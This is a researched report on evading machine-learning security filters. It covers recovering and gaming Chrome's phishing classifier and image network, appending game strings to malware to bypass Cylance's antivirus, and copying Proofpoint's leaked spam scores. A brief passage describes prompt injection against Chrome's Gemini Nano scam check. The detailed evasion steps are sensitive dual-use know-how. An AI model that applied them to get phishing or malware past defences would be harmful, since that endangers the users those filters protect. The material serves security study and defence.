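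Liang and colleagues concluded that if Google used only long phrases, this would defeat blind guessing but not an attacker who takes phrases from real web pages, since people write a limited number of phrases. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, supported this by taking their guesses from phishing and legitimate websites instead of general text collections. They recovered 878 of the 995 features in about 12 hours, compared with 801 in about 26 hours for the earlier study, and knew at least part of 1,952 of the 2,130 rules. Security software for files, such as Cylance's antivirus product with its hashed strings, has the same weakness.

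Google also seems to have changed the rules little between the two studies. Liang and colleagues tested Chrome 45 and Lei and colleagues used Chromium 72, but both found 2,130 rules and the same 563 and 432 hashed features in the two main groups. Retraining could have changed the weights, but an attacker who had already recovered the features would not have had to recover them again.

### The altered pages of 2016

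Liang and colleagues tested what they had learned on 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public website that collects reports of phishing. First they added features that lower the score. They needed an average of 2.2 structural features per page (at most 6) or 3.7 words or phrases (at most 17). For many pages, one addition was enough. All 100 pages then opened in Chrome without a warning.

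One of them imitated the Chase Bank login page and scored 0.9986. Adding six terms lowered the score to 0.2784. In the formula, x fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, an average of 1.25 per added term.

Liang and colleagues also tried removing features that raise the score. This took more care, because the same feature could raise the score in one rule and lower it in another. They wrote a program that recalculated the score after each possible removal, and found that removing at most five features was enough for any of the 100 pages. For the Chase page, changing four terms reduced the score to 0.4591.

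The missing fifth of the features thus made no difference to the result. An attacker needs to know only enough rules to push the score below 0.5. The attacker can also keep the page looking like the original by adding content that the filter reads but the visitor cannot see. Google's developers overlooked this in 2010 when, according to Liang and colleagues, they argued that such attacks would be limited or expensive because a disguised page would no longer look like the original.

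### The same attack at three levels of knowledge

Lei and colleagues objected that some of the changes made in 2016 could spoil a page's appearance or stop it from working. They used only changes that preserved the page's appearance and function, and they did not change its address. Screenshots of the original and altered pages were identical.

The study began with 3,000 phishing sites from PhishTank. Before any were altered, the filter on its own flagged only 305, missing about nine in ten. Google's blacklist may have covered many of the sites the filter missed. The attack results apply only to the 305 that the filter flagged.

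Lei and colleagues then simulated three attackers. The white-box attacker knew the recovered rules and their weights, and always made the change that lowered the score most. The gray-box attacker knew the rules but not the weights, and had to try changes to see which helped. The black-box attacker, who knew neither, altered one part of the page after another and, if that was not enough, added invisible parts taken from legitimate sites and kept those that lowered the score.

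| What the attacker knew | Pages that evaded the filter | Average time per page | Features changed per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 305 of 305 | 0.06 seconds | 1.3 |
| Rules only | 305 of 305 | 0.15 seconds | 6.0 |
| Neither, changing existing parts only | 298 of 305 | 0.24 seconds | 5.0 |
| Neither, after adding parts as well | 305 of 305 | Up to 0.3 seconds more for the last 7 pages | Not given |

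The averages combine the figures that Lei and colleagues give for each range of scores. The black-box attacker needed at least 543 additions for each of the last seven pages, and 1,032 for the hardest one. All these additions changed only one or two rules, which shows how inefficient it is to add things without knowing what the filter measures.

Knowledge of the filter therefore made the attack faster and reduced the number of changes, but it did not affect whether the attack succeeded. It also did not save computing time overall. Guessing the features took about 12 hours, and the white-box attacker then saved less than 0.2 seconds per page compared with the black-box attacker. At that rate, the attacker would recover those 12 hours only after about 250,000 pages.

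This result depends on all three attackers seeing the score after every change. Chrome does not display the score, so Lei and colleagues built their own copy of Chromium with an extra instruction that printed it. Their black-box attacker therefore had considerable inside knowledge, having already found the scoring function inside the product. This assumption is realistic for software on the attacker's own machine, but it would not hold for a detector on a server that returns only a verdict.

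Lei and colleagues acknowledge that without scores, the white-box attacker could still make many favourable changes in one step, but the other two would have nothing to guide them. They left that case for future work. Knowledge of the rules would probably matter most there, so the table likely understates the value of that knowledge in general.

Some rules used only features that appeared in no other rule, so an attacker could trigger or disable them without affecting other rules. Lei and colleagues found 73 such rules that they could use, about 3% of the total. In a side experiment, the white-box and gray-box attackers got all 305 phishing pages past the filter using only these rules. Setting these rules' values to 0 did not change how the filter classified the 305 phishing pages or 15,000 legitimate ones, so Lei and colleagues recommend removing such rules.

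They also proposed a defence called Pelican, which compares a new page with phishing pages that the filter has caught recently. It recognised all 915 altered pages (305 for each attacker), because the alterations left most of each page's structure unchanged. However, if an attacker alters a page before first publishing it, Pelican has no original to compare it with.

### Transfer to Bitdefender

Lei and colleagues also tried the altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender. They knew nothing about its design except that some processing happens on Bitdefender's servers. TrafficLight flagged only 32 of the 305 original pages, so they used the three altered versions of those 32.

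| Attacker's knowledge of Google's filter | Altered pages that also evaded TrafficLight |
|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Neither | 26 of 32 (81%) |

The more the attacker knew about Google's filter, the worse the evasions transferred to TrafficLight. Lei and colleagues explain that the white-box attacker made a few small changes tailored to Google's rules, while the black-box attacker made more changes that were not specific to those rules. By their count, the black-box attacker did not change more of Google's features than the gray-box attacker did. The black-box attacker's additional effect on TrafficLight therefore probably came from changes to parts of the page that Google's filter did not measure.

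With only 32 pages, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between 0 and 26 is too large to be chance. So detailed knowledge of one product is of limited use against another, at least if the attacker stops as soon as the first product's score falls below the threshold. A white-box attacker who wanted the pages to evade other products too could push the score as low as possible, as Biggio and colleagues did, but Lei and colleagues did not test this.

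### The image classifier

In 2016, Liang and colleagues suggested that Google put a deep neural network in the browser. Such a network computes its own features from the raw page, and they argued that even someone with a complete copy of the model could not work out which part of the page to change.

Google later added a neural network that examines how the page looks. Miao, Feng and colleagues, including Liang and two others from the 2016 study, attacked it and described how it works in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). Chrome takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it to 224 by 224 and passes it to the network. The network returns 19 numbers, one for a harmless page and 18 for different types of phishing. Each phishing type has its own threshold, and Chrome treats the page as possible phishing if any of the 18 numbers exceeds its threshold.

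The older filter remained in use alongside the new one. By then, when a page scored above 0.5, Chrome reported it to Google instead of immediately showing a warning, and blocked the page if Google confirmed that it was phishing. A page that scored below the threshold would not reach Google by this route.

Miao and colleagues found the network in much the same way as the earlier team had found the rules, and copied it from the browser's memory. It was a file of about 3 megabytes in a standard format and included the weights. Google had hashed the names of the 18 types. The attack did not require the names, but Miao and colleagues could guess from the results that the types stood for frequently imitated companies such as Microsoft, Netflix and Facebook.

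The file's format is meant for phones and other small devices. It stores numbers in rounded form and does not support calculating gradients, so Miao and colleagues rebuilt the network in a format that does, adding steps to imitate the rounding. The copy and the original both classified 20 test pages correctly.

The evasion had three stages:

1. **Altering the small image.** The attacker uses the gradient to change pixels in the 48 by 48 version until the network judges it harmless. A second model estimates where people look on a web page, so that the attacker can choose pixels that matter to the network but attract little attention.
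2. **Working back to full size.** Every pixel in the small image summarises about 900 pixels on a full-size screen of 1920 by 1080. The attacker has to find a full-size image that shrinks to exactly the altered small one, and spreads the changes evenly so that no single spot stands out.
3. **Building the page.** The attacker puts the changes into the page as faint background images, so that the buttons and input fields still work.

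The second stage is a form of the inverse feature mapping problem. The attacker could solve it because they knew exactly how Chrome shrinks a screenshot. Each page took 10.7 minutes on average, and most of that time went to this stage.

Miao and colleagues collected 135 real phishing pages that the network flagged, and all 135 got past it after the changes. For 20 pages they also had to evade the older filter, and adding words by the 2016 method still worked. They ran the test in a version of Chromium they had modified to check pages on a local server, so that the altered pages would not leak out.

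In a test of whether people would notice the changes, 23 computer science students viewed original and altered pages for five seconds each and were asked to point out anything odd. Even though they were looking for changes, the students correctly identified only 34% of the altered pages, and they wrongly reported something on 33% of the originals. The two figures are not quite comparable, because for an altered page the students also had to point to the right place.

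The 2016 suggestion had failed, at least for this network. It was probably right that nobody could interpret the network's internal features, but an attacker with the weights does not need to, because the gradient shows which pixels to change. Miao and colleagues did not try the attack without the weights, so it remains unclear how much the weights contributed.

### Two proposed defences

Miao and colleagues tested two defences on the 135 altered pages. After they retrained the network on 50 of the pages, it recognised all of the other 85. Smoothing each screenshot before passing it to the network, which blurs small changes, restored detection for 92 of the 135 pages, or 68%.

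Both results show only how the defences cope with evasions already made for the old version. They do not show what would happen if an attacker extracted the retrained network from the next version of Chrome and repeated the procedure. Miao and colleagues expect attackers to adapt. They do not report how often the two defences would flag legitimate pages, which Google would need to know before using either. They advise Google to retrain the network regularly on altered pages and not to keep the same weights for long.

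### Google's changes and the system since 2025

None of the three papers reports a reply from Google. Google changed the filter over these years, but there is no public evidence that the attacks prompted the changes. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad and colleagues (2024) studied the source code of Chrome versions 79 to 108. Over those versions, Google added the visual features and an optional mode called Enhanced Protection, and began to update the model separately from the browser. Separate updates make it easier for Google to replace a model that attackers have learned to evade.

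Pourmohamad and colleagues point out that the filter's detections contribute to the blocklist of Google's Safe Browsing service, which Firefox, Safari and Opera also use. A page that evades the filter in Chrome may therefore take longer to appear on the list that protects those browsers.

Chromium's documentation describes client-side phishing detection as a model that runs on the pages a user visits. In May 2025, with version 137, Google added another check on the user's computer, at first for fake technical support. Pages of this kind claim that the visitor's computer has a serious problem and try to sell a repair or gain remote access. Bawa and colleagues describe how the check works:

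1. Chrome watches for behaviour that is typical of such pages, such as an attempt to take control of the keyboard.
2. If it finds any, it gives the content of the page to Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the computer, and asks about matters such as the page's purpose.
3. Chrome sends the answers to Safe Browsing, which combines them with other information about the site and makes the final decision.
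4. If Safe Browsing considers the page a likely scam, Chrome displays a warning.

Chrome sends the answers only for users who have turned on Enhanced Protection, which the blog Educated Guesswork notes is not the default. Other users benefit later, when Google adds the scam pages it has found to its blocklists. At launch, Google planned to bring the check to Android during 2025 and to extend it to other scams, such as fake parcel tracking and unpaid road tolls, so later versions may differ in detail.

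This arrangement exposes less to an attacker than the 2016 filter did. Gemini Nano extracts features, and the model that makes the decision stays on Google's servers, so the check is gray-box in Kaspersky's terms. On their own machine, an attacker can still study what triggers the check and how Gemini Nano responds to a page, but cannot calculate the final verdict.

The language model also introduces a new weakness, because it reads text the attacker wrote. Bawa and colleagues name prompt injection as a possible attack that Google is studying with researchers. In this attack, a page contains instructions meant to influence the model's answer.

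## The Cylance antivirus bypass, 2019

Cylance marketed its antivirus software mainly on its machine learning model. In July 2019, two researchers in Sydney published a way to get well-known malware past that model. They were Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the security company Skylight Cyber. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how they copied text strings from a computer game and appended them to malicious files. The files still did the same harm, but Cylance's product scored most of them as benign. As with Chrome's phishing filter, the vendor had shipped the model to its customers and stored the strings in it only as hashes.

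According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance claimed its detector could recognise malware two years before anyone wrote it. Ryan Permeh, who founded the company and designed the model, said Cylance trained it on about a billion files and retrained it only about every six months. Customers liked the infrequent updates, but they also meant an evasion could stay useful for months. BlackBerry had bought Cylance earlier that year for $1.4 billion.

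In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said he and Zini wanted a product that relied almost entirely on machine learning, which ruled out Symantec and Trend Micro. They tried to get CrowdStrike's product but found it harder to obtain, whereas anyone could download Cylance's. The analysis, bypass and write-up took them about a week.

### What each source of knowledge contributed

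The researchers first needed a way to tell whether a change to a file had helped. At its most detailed setting, the product's log recorded a score for each file. They scanned known good and bad files and found that the scores ran from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign. A high score therefore means a file is more benign, unlike in the examples in the first section. They changed one byte of Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords from Windows. This is enough to defeat a signature for that exact file, but Cylance's model still classified it as malicious, with a score of −852.

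Patents and public talks helped the researchers navigate the software. One of these sources described the engine as an "ensemble", a group of models that work together, and the researchers found the same word in the part of the code that loads the model. This probably saved them some searching. But they also found the code easy to follow, even though Cylance had scrambled it, so they might well have located that part without the publications.

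The researchers learned the most from the shipped code, which included the feature extractor and a scoring component that they could run on any file. For the altered Mimikatz, this component returned −0.852764, which matches the −852 in the log. They could test changes on their own computer as often as they liked and follow the calculation step by step. Cylance had encrypted the model file, but the program also contained the key.

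| Source | What the researchers learned from it |
|---|---|
| Detailed log | The score of each scanned file and the range of scores |
| Patents and talks | The general design, and a term to look for in the code |
| Shipped code | How the product extracts features, and a way to score any file locally |
| Model file | The weights, the hashes of the strings, and a list of exceptions |

They did not have Cylance's training data, but otherwise they knew about as much as an outsider can know about a model.

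### The recovered model

Cylance's extractor first measured many properties of a program file. These ranged from simple ones, such as the number and names of its sections, to more complex ones, such as the number of imported functions that malware can use to insert code into another running program. The extractor then compared each property with a list of known values. For example, it compared the date stamp in the file's header with 3,523 date ranges. Each match raised or lowered one or more numbers in a list of 7,000, and this list was the model's input.

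Permeh told Vice that the engine looked at 4 million features. That figure is compatible with the 7,000 figure if, as Skylight Cyber suspected, Cylance started training with a much larger set and kept only the most useful features.

The model reduced the 7,000 numbers to 256, turned those into another 256, and turned these into a single score. With x as the list of features, the calculation was

score = g₃(C · g₂(B · g₁(A · x)))

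A, B and C are matrices (tables) of weights. Multiplying by A produces 256 weighted sums of the features, B produces 256 weighted sums of those results, and C combines those into one. After each multiplication, the model passed the results through an activation function (g₁, g₂ and g₃), which squeezes large positive and negative numbers into a fixed range. Without these functions, the three steps would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the model would be a linear detector like the spam filters of 2005.

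The three tables have about 1.86 million weights in total, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The tables were probably the neural network itself, because a basic neural network does exactly this calculation. The researchers, who stressed that they were not experts in machine learning, thought the tables approximated one.

### Centroids

A second mechanism could override the score if the file closely resembled one of a few dozen known families of programs. Cylance called these exceptions centroids. A centroid is the central point of a group.

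Cylance had published the idea years earlier. In *Hunting for Malware with Machine Learning*, a post on the company's blog, Wallace (2015) explained how he had used a centroid, or central point, to search Cylance's collection for relatives of a little-known piece of malware. Each file is a point whose coordinates are its features, and similar files lie close together. The search returned every file within a chosen radius of the centroid.

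The use of centroids to overrule a model appears in a Cylance patent by Luan, Wolff and Wallace (2019), in *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval*. The patent office granted it in September 2019, but had published the application in April 2018, so the researchers could have read it. They do not say which patents they used. The patent describes roughly this procedure:

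1. The main model divides files into a malicious side and a benign side.
2. On the malicious side, the vendor looks for clusters of similar files that include no known malware. These are probably false alarms.
3. The vendor draws a region around each cluster. The centre can be the average of the files in it, and the radius reaches far enough to include them all.
4. If a region is too large, the vendor replaces it with several smaller ones.
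5. When a new file falls inside a region, the product treats it as benign, whatever the main model's verdict.

The vendor can also add centroids to catch malware that the model has wrongly classified as benign. It can send new centroids to customers as small updates, without retraining the model. Skylight Cyber guessed that Cylance's developers had added the mechanism in a hurry to fix some embarrassing mistakes. The patent makes this less likely, since it describes the mechanism in detail and Cylance first applied for it in September 2016.

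Each exception covers the files for which

√( Σ (xᵢ − cᵢ)² ) ≤ r

where xᵢ is the file's value for feature i, cᵢ is the centre's value and r is the radius. The researchers considered altering a malicious file until it fell inside one of these regions, but soon gave up. Suppose the comparison covers 5,000 features and the radius is 5 (both invented figures). A malicious file that matches the centre exactly in 4,900 features and differs by 1 in each of the other 100 is at a distance of √100 = 10, which is still twice as far away as the exception allows. The attacker would have to match nearly all the features at once, including some that are very hard to change in a working program.

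### From the exceptions to a game

The researchers then looked for a bias in the main model, meaning a small group of features that strongly affected the score and that an attacker could change easily. They found a candidate in how the extractor handled text. The extractor hashed every string in the file and looked up each hash in a large database inside the model. Each match triggered an action that changed the list of features.

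Strings are much easier to change than most other features. Reducing the number of sections in a program, for instance, means rebuilding it, and each program has to be rebuilt separately. But an attacker can add strings to the unused bytes at the end of a file, so the same addition works for almost any program, and the inverse feature mapping problem hardly arises.

Ashkenazy and Zini could read the hashes but not the strings behind them. In the Chrome case, the attackers had recovered strings by hashing millions of guesses. Ashkenazy and Zini instead used the exceptions to make one informed guess. Each centroid had a name, and one was named after a popular online game. They reasoned that Cylance might have made an exception for the game because the model kept flagging it, and might later have retrained the model with the game labelled as benign. If so, the model could have learned to treat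 the game's strings as strong evidence that a file was harmless.

The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 megabytes of strings from its main program and appended them to the altered Mimikatz. The score rose from −852 to +999. They then discarded every string whose hash was not in Cylance's database. The remaining strings, about 60 kilobytes, had much the same effect.

A simplified calculation shows how harmless text can outweigh a file full of malicious code. Suppose the evidence in a file adds up to −1.25, and the activation function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, turns this into a score of −0.85. The attacker adds 1,000 strings, each of which raises the sum by only 0.005. The sum is now −1.25 + 5 = 3.75, and the score is 0.999. The malicious evidence is all still there and counts as much as before. (The figures are invented, and the real model had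 two further layers.)

Some press reports, including SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, blamed the bias on Cylance's exemption of the game's files. However, the altered malware almost certainly did not match the exception for the game, for the same reason the researchers had given up their first plan. It passed because the main model gave it a high score, and the scores still varied from file to file. The researchers were also only conjecturing about how the model acquired the bias. A model trained on many popular games as examples of benign files might have learned the same thing without any exceptions. Permeh told Vice that in learning what good files look like, the model might have overestimated how good some of their attributes were, which fits either explanation.

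### Results

The researchers next tried the ten types of malware that the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit, listed as the most common in May 2019. All ten got past the detector. The researchers then tested 384 malicious files downloaded from online collections. Vice reports the results with one copy of the strings per file, and Skylight Cyber reports the results with several copies.

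| Files | Score before | Score after | Share judged benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimikatz with one byte changed | −852 | +999 | – |
| WannaCry ransomware | −1,000 | +545 | – |
| 384 files, strings added once | −920 (average) | +630 (average) | About 84% |
| 384 files, strings added several times | −920 (average) | +750 (average) | 88.54% |

The starting average of −920 shows that the detector had been working well. No file can score below −1,000, so at least about 92% of the 384 files must have had negative scores before the change. The perfect result for the top ten adds little evidence to the larger test, because a method that works on 84% of files would get all ten past the detector about one time in six.

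The highest figure, 88.54%, represents 340 of the 384 files, nearly 20 more than with a single copy. This improvement suggests that each additional copy raised the same feature values again, since a second copy would have made no difference if the extractor had recorded only whether a string was present.

Other parts of the product could still have stopped malware that received a high score, so the researchers ran altered hacking tools and malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance. The product did not block them. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the machine learning took precedence. Kaspersky's argument that fooling one model will not get malware past a whole product holds only if the other layers can overrule that model, and in these tests they did not.

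### How much the inside knowledge added

The researchers did not repeat the attack without inside knowledge, so it is unclear exactly how much that knowledge helped. The clue from the exceptions was probably useful but not essential, because in September 2019 they reported that strings from many other games worked just as well. An attacker with only the product and its log could have appended text from a few popular programs and watched how the scores changed. This would have been a good-word attack, like the one Lowd and Meek carried out on spam filters 14 years earlier. Martijn Grooten, the editor of *Virus Bulletin*, told Vice that he found the reverse engineering impressive but the result unsurprising, because a detector of this kind can be expected to accept files that look like benign ones.

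Knowledge of the product saved the researchers time. They learned from the code that strings were worth trying among thousands of features, the local scoring component let them test changes quickly, and the hashes let them cut the added data from 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes. The log was probably the most important source, because anyone who can see the scores can find a bias by trial and error.

They also left much of what they knew unused. With the weights, they could have calculated gradients to find which strings raised the score most. Instead, they kept every string that appeared in the database, even though some may have lowered the score. A fairly crude attack therefore achieved the 88.54%, and someone with the same access and more machine learning experience might have done better.

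### Two success rates

On 1 August 2019, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors deal with software flaws, published *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*. The note gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance found a rate of 50% in its own tests.

The 85% is presumably a rounded version of the researchers' figures. The difference from 50% is too large to be an accident of sampling, because with 384 files the margin of error is only about 4 percentage points. CERT/CC does not explain how Cylance arrived at its figure, but there are several possible reasons for the gap:

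- **Different files:** Cylance may have tested malware that its model recognised more firmly, so that the same strings did not raise the score far enough.
- **Different additions:** The researchers got their best result with several copies of the strings, and Cylance may have used only one, or another selection.
- **Different versions:** Cylance said that it was on its sixth generation of models, and the two sides may have tested different ones.
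- **Different definitions of success:** Cylance may have counted only files that got past every part of the product, including its cloud scoring. The researchers' figures for the 384 files concern the score.

The last explanation best fits Cylance's public statements, in which the company stressed that the bypass affected only one component. CERT/CC's wording, a "bypass creation success rate", may also mean that Cylance counted attempts to produce a working bypass, not files. Cylance did not publish enough to confirm either interpretation.

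CERT/CC considered the difference unimportant in practice, because the attacker would need little effort at either rate. Even at 50%, an attacker with three unrelated pieces of malware would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting at least one through. The attacker could also test them beforehand on a private copy of the product and use only those that worked. The method would also take little skill because, as CERT/CC notes, it involves adding strings to malware, not rewriting it.

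### "Universal"

Ashkenazy and Zini did not notify Cylance before publishing. Zini said in SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* that they considered their finding a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and that researchers less often give vendors advance notice of bypasses. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called publishing without notice completely irresponsible. However, the researchers at first withheld the strings and the name of the game, and they gave Cylance the technical details it needed to fix the problem.

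Cylance first said, also in SecurityWeek, that it would check whether the bypass was genuine or the researchers had set up the product incorrectly. BlackBerry (2019) soon confirmed the problem and promised an automatic update. In a fuller statement on 21 July, BlackBerry (2019) said that the technique got past one of the anti-malware components "in certain circumstances" and was not a universal bypass.

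The two sides used the word "universal" differently. Skylight Cyber meant that an attacker could add the same strings to almost any malicious program without adapting them. The results support this, although the strongest version of the attack still failed on 44 of the 384 files. BlackBerry objected that the product had other defences, including memory protection and controls on scripts and devices. These might well stop some attacks that begin with an altered file. However, BlackBerry did not say what the "certain circumstances" were, and the tests on virtual machines show that the other defences did not stop every such file.

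### The fix

BlackBerry described three changes. First, it added checks to the parser, the part of the extractor that reads the file, to detect manipulated features and keep them from affecting the score. Second, it changed the model to detect when certain features had too much weight relative to the rest, as in the simplified calculation above, where the strings contributed +5 and everything else only −1.25. Third, it removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

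Ashkenazy had predicted that a real solution would take time. He told SearchSecurity that Cylance could quickly block the particular strings, but that attackers would easily get around this. To remove the bias itself, the company would have to choose its features differently, rely far less on strings, retrain the model and test it thoroughly. He also pointed out to Vice that the bias was there to stop the model from flagging games by mistake, so removing it could bring the false alarms back. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. The three changes go further than blocking particular strings, but BlackBerry did not answer Ashkenazy's objection in its statement, which does not mention their effect on the false positive rate.

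By 21 July, Cylance had fixed the problem for files it scored in the cloud, and the new software for customers' computers was due within days. By 31 July, the company had told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the problem and installed the patch automatically. CERT/CC advised that any affected product that had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July should have received the patch. A computer that stayed offline would have kept the old model. On 2 August, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), that referred users to CERT/CC's note.

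On 7 September, the researchers presented their work at a conference in Sydney and reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus. Cylance had told them that it had fixed the business edition, CylancePROTECT, but they had no copy to test. The researchers also published the name of the game and the list of strings while, by their own account, home users were still exposed. In July, Zini had told SecurityWeek that they did not intend to release the information needed to carry out the bypass.

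BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), published the same month, reports that the testing company SE Labs altered common malware with the researchers' technique and others, and that the machine learning features in the latest version of CylancePROTECT detected every altered file. This does not contradict the researchers' statement, because the test covered the business edition. The result is good evidence that the published method no longer worked on that edition, although BlackBerry had requested the test and its summary does not say how many files SE Labs used. The summary also does not mention any attempt to reverse engineer the new model and look for another bias, so whether one could be found remains an open question, as it does for Chrome's retrained image classifier.

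In October 2019, two Cylance employees, Slawinski and Fu, gave a talk called *Adversarial ML* on the kind of weakness involved in the bypass. Their example was an image classifier that learns to recognise wolves by the snow in the background, because most photographs of wolves include snow. They used the term "snow features" for properties that help a model classify items only because they often occur with one class. BlackBerry's *Adversarial ML* (2019), a written version of the talk, adds that files also have snow features, which often accompany malware but do not affect what the program does. An attacker can change these without breaking the malware. Examples in the slides include certain strings, header information and file size.

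Slawinski and Fu listed four defences for CylancePROTECT: reducing the model's reliance on snow features, using more sophisticated training methods, adding altered malware to the training data, and anomaly detection. For anomaly detection, the vendor would also model what ordinary files look like, so that a file altered to deceive the classifier stands out as improbable. Ransomware with a large block of game text at the end would be a good candidate for detection this way. Other researchers were meanwhile working on models in which adding content to a file cannot make it look safer.

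### Whether the method carries over to other products

CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the researchers' strings from working and to make similar bypasses harder to find. It did not expect an easy solution to the wider problem, because it saw Cylance's reliance on a few details as a common weakness of machine learning. It thought the features remaining in Cylance's model would almost certainly still give attackers enough to manipulate, and that the researchers' method of recovering features would probably work on other security products that use machine learning.

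CERT/CC based the first of these two judgements on an analogy between Cylance's detector, which was a neural network, and the neural networks for recognising faces or road scenes that researchers had already fooled. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would make such attacks harder. The PDFrate experiments of 2014 had shown that attacks could succeed despite the constraints of the PDF format, but PDFrate did not use a neural network, and it examined PDF files rather than Windows programs.

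The judgement about other products seems sound for any that ship their extractor and model to the customer, since reverse engineering does not depend on the type of model. But the recovered features may not lead to a working bypass. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that this would depend on how heavily a product relies on its model. He thought Symantec and Trend Micro relied on theirs too little to be at risk, and suspected that Deep Instinct and Endgame might be vulnerable to the same process, though probably not to the same trick. He and Zini had not tested any of these products.

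CERT/CC and Skylight Cyber both recommended keeping signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning. Skylight Cyber pointed out that a product with several detection systems needs frequent updates and uses more of the computer's resources, so it loses two of the advantages that Cylance had advertised.

### What became of the product

BlackBerry kept Cylance for another five years. In December 2024 it agreed to sell the endpoint products to the American security company Arctic Wolf for $160 million in cash, subject to adjustments, and about 5.5 million Arctic Wolf shares, according to Morrison Foerster (2024), the law firm that advised BlackBerry. SecurityBrief US's *Arctic Wolf finalises acquisition of BlackBerry's Cylance* (2025) reported the completion of the sale on 4 February 2025. Arctic Wolf added the technology to its Aurora platform and sells it as Aurora Endpoint Security.

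## Proofpoint's leaked email scores, 2019

On 7 September 2019, Nick Landers and Will Pearce showed how attackers could use machine learning themselves in *42*, a talk at the security conference DerbyCon (Landers and Pearce, 2019). Both worked for Silent Break Security, a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them. One of their targets was Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter that companies place in front of their mail servers.

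The filter wrote scores into the messages it processed. Pearce and Landers trained a substitute model on those scores, so the attack did not require the filter's code or its model.

### How the scores got out

The filter added a header with details of its spam rating to each message before passing it on, and anyone who could open the delivered message could view that header.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title swaps two digits of the official number CVE-2019-20634, describes a way to see the filter's ratings without access to a customer's mailbox. An outsider sends a message of their choosing to an address that does not exist at a company. The filter rates the message, adds the header and passes it to the company's mail server. That server finds no such recipient and returns the message to the sender with the header, which shows how the filter rated it. Cylance's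 detailed log revealed similar information, but only to someone who had installed the product.

### The copy

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, describe their published code, Proof Pudding, as a way to attack the filter by stealing scored datasets and building a copycat model. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a copy of the case study in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, the header contained several scores, so the researchers first checked how these correlated. They picked one that was related to the spam score, the phishing score and the main engine's score. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers meaning safer messages.

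They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the text of a message. The network's input was a "bag of words", which records the words in a message but not their order, so "Please pay the invoice" and "the invoice please pay" produce the same input.

The scores were essential for this training because every message in a collection of delivered mail would otherwise have had the same label, "delivered", and a model cannot learn to tell two classes apart from examples of only one. The researchers could use the scores to distinguish messages the filter had rated very safe from those it had rated doubtful.

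Pearce and Landers searched the copy for words linked to especially good or bad scores. The case study lists a few of each, and some make sense, such as business vocabulary with good scores and a term from mass mailings with a bad one. But one of the good words looks like a name, which may reflect whose mail was in the collection more than what the filter measured.

This is a general weakness of the method, because a copy whose only inputs are words can link scores only to words. If a company's trusted supplier always mentions its own name, the copy will rate the name as a good word, even if the real filter bases its score on the sender's address. An attacker would then gain nothing by adding the name to a message from an unknown address. Sending two test messages that differ only in that word would reveal the mistake, provided both scores came back.

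### Whether any emails got through

The ATLAS case study claims that the researchers used what they had learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored well, and so bypassed it. AVID's entry makes the same claim and adds that the filter labels a message as spam if its overall score is too low. Neither source gives a success rate, nor does Pearce and Landers' description of their code, so it is unclear how many emails the researchers sent, how much the scores improved and how many messages arrived.

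Proofpoint disputes that a good score leads to delivery. According to the company, the copied score is an interim result that the product does not use directly to block spam. The engine that calculates it, MLX, handles only spam, not viruses or other malware.

A higher interim score probably helps a message somewhat, since the researchers chose a score that rose and fell with the others. However, they observed this correlation in their collected mail, and it might not hold for messages written to raise one score. The evidence supports the claim that outsiders could learn which messages the filter would score well. There is much weaker evidence that this knowledge got malicious email delivered, especially compared with the Cylance case, where the researchers ran the altered malware on protected machines.

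### Four scores and four verdicts

A simple filter shows why a score gives away so much more than a hard label. Suppose the filter checks three features of a message: whether it contains a link, whether the subject is in capitals and whether it quotes an earlier message. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The score is

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where b is the score of a plain message. With invented numbers, b = 600, a link costs 250 points (w₁ = −250), capitals cost 60 (w₂ = −60) and a quoted message earns 200 (w₃ = +200). As in Proofpoint's case, higher is safer. The filter blocks anything below 500. The attacker knows the three features but none of these numbers, and sends four test messages.

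| Test message | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 600 | Delivered |
| Link only | 350 | Blocked |
| Capitals only | 540 | Delivered |
| Quoted message only | 800 | Delivered |

An attacker who sees the scores can subtract the first from each of the others to get all three weights, and then calculate the score of any message without sending it. Suppose they want to deliver a link in a message whose subject is in capitals. That message would score 290. Adding a quoted message raises the score to 490, and removing the capitals raises it to 550. This must be enough, because the filter has already delivered a message that scored 540.

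An attacker who sees only the verdicts learns that adding a link gets a plain message blocked and that adding capitals does not. They can't tell whether quoting helps, because the plain message passes without it. If quoting lowered the score by 50 points instead of raising it by 200, all four verdicts would stay the same, but a message with both a link and a quotation would score 300 and fail.

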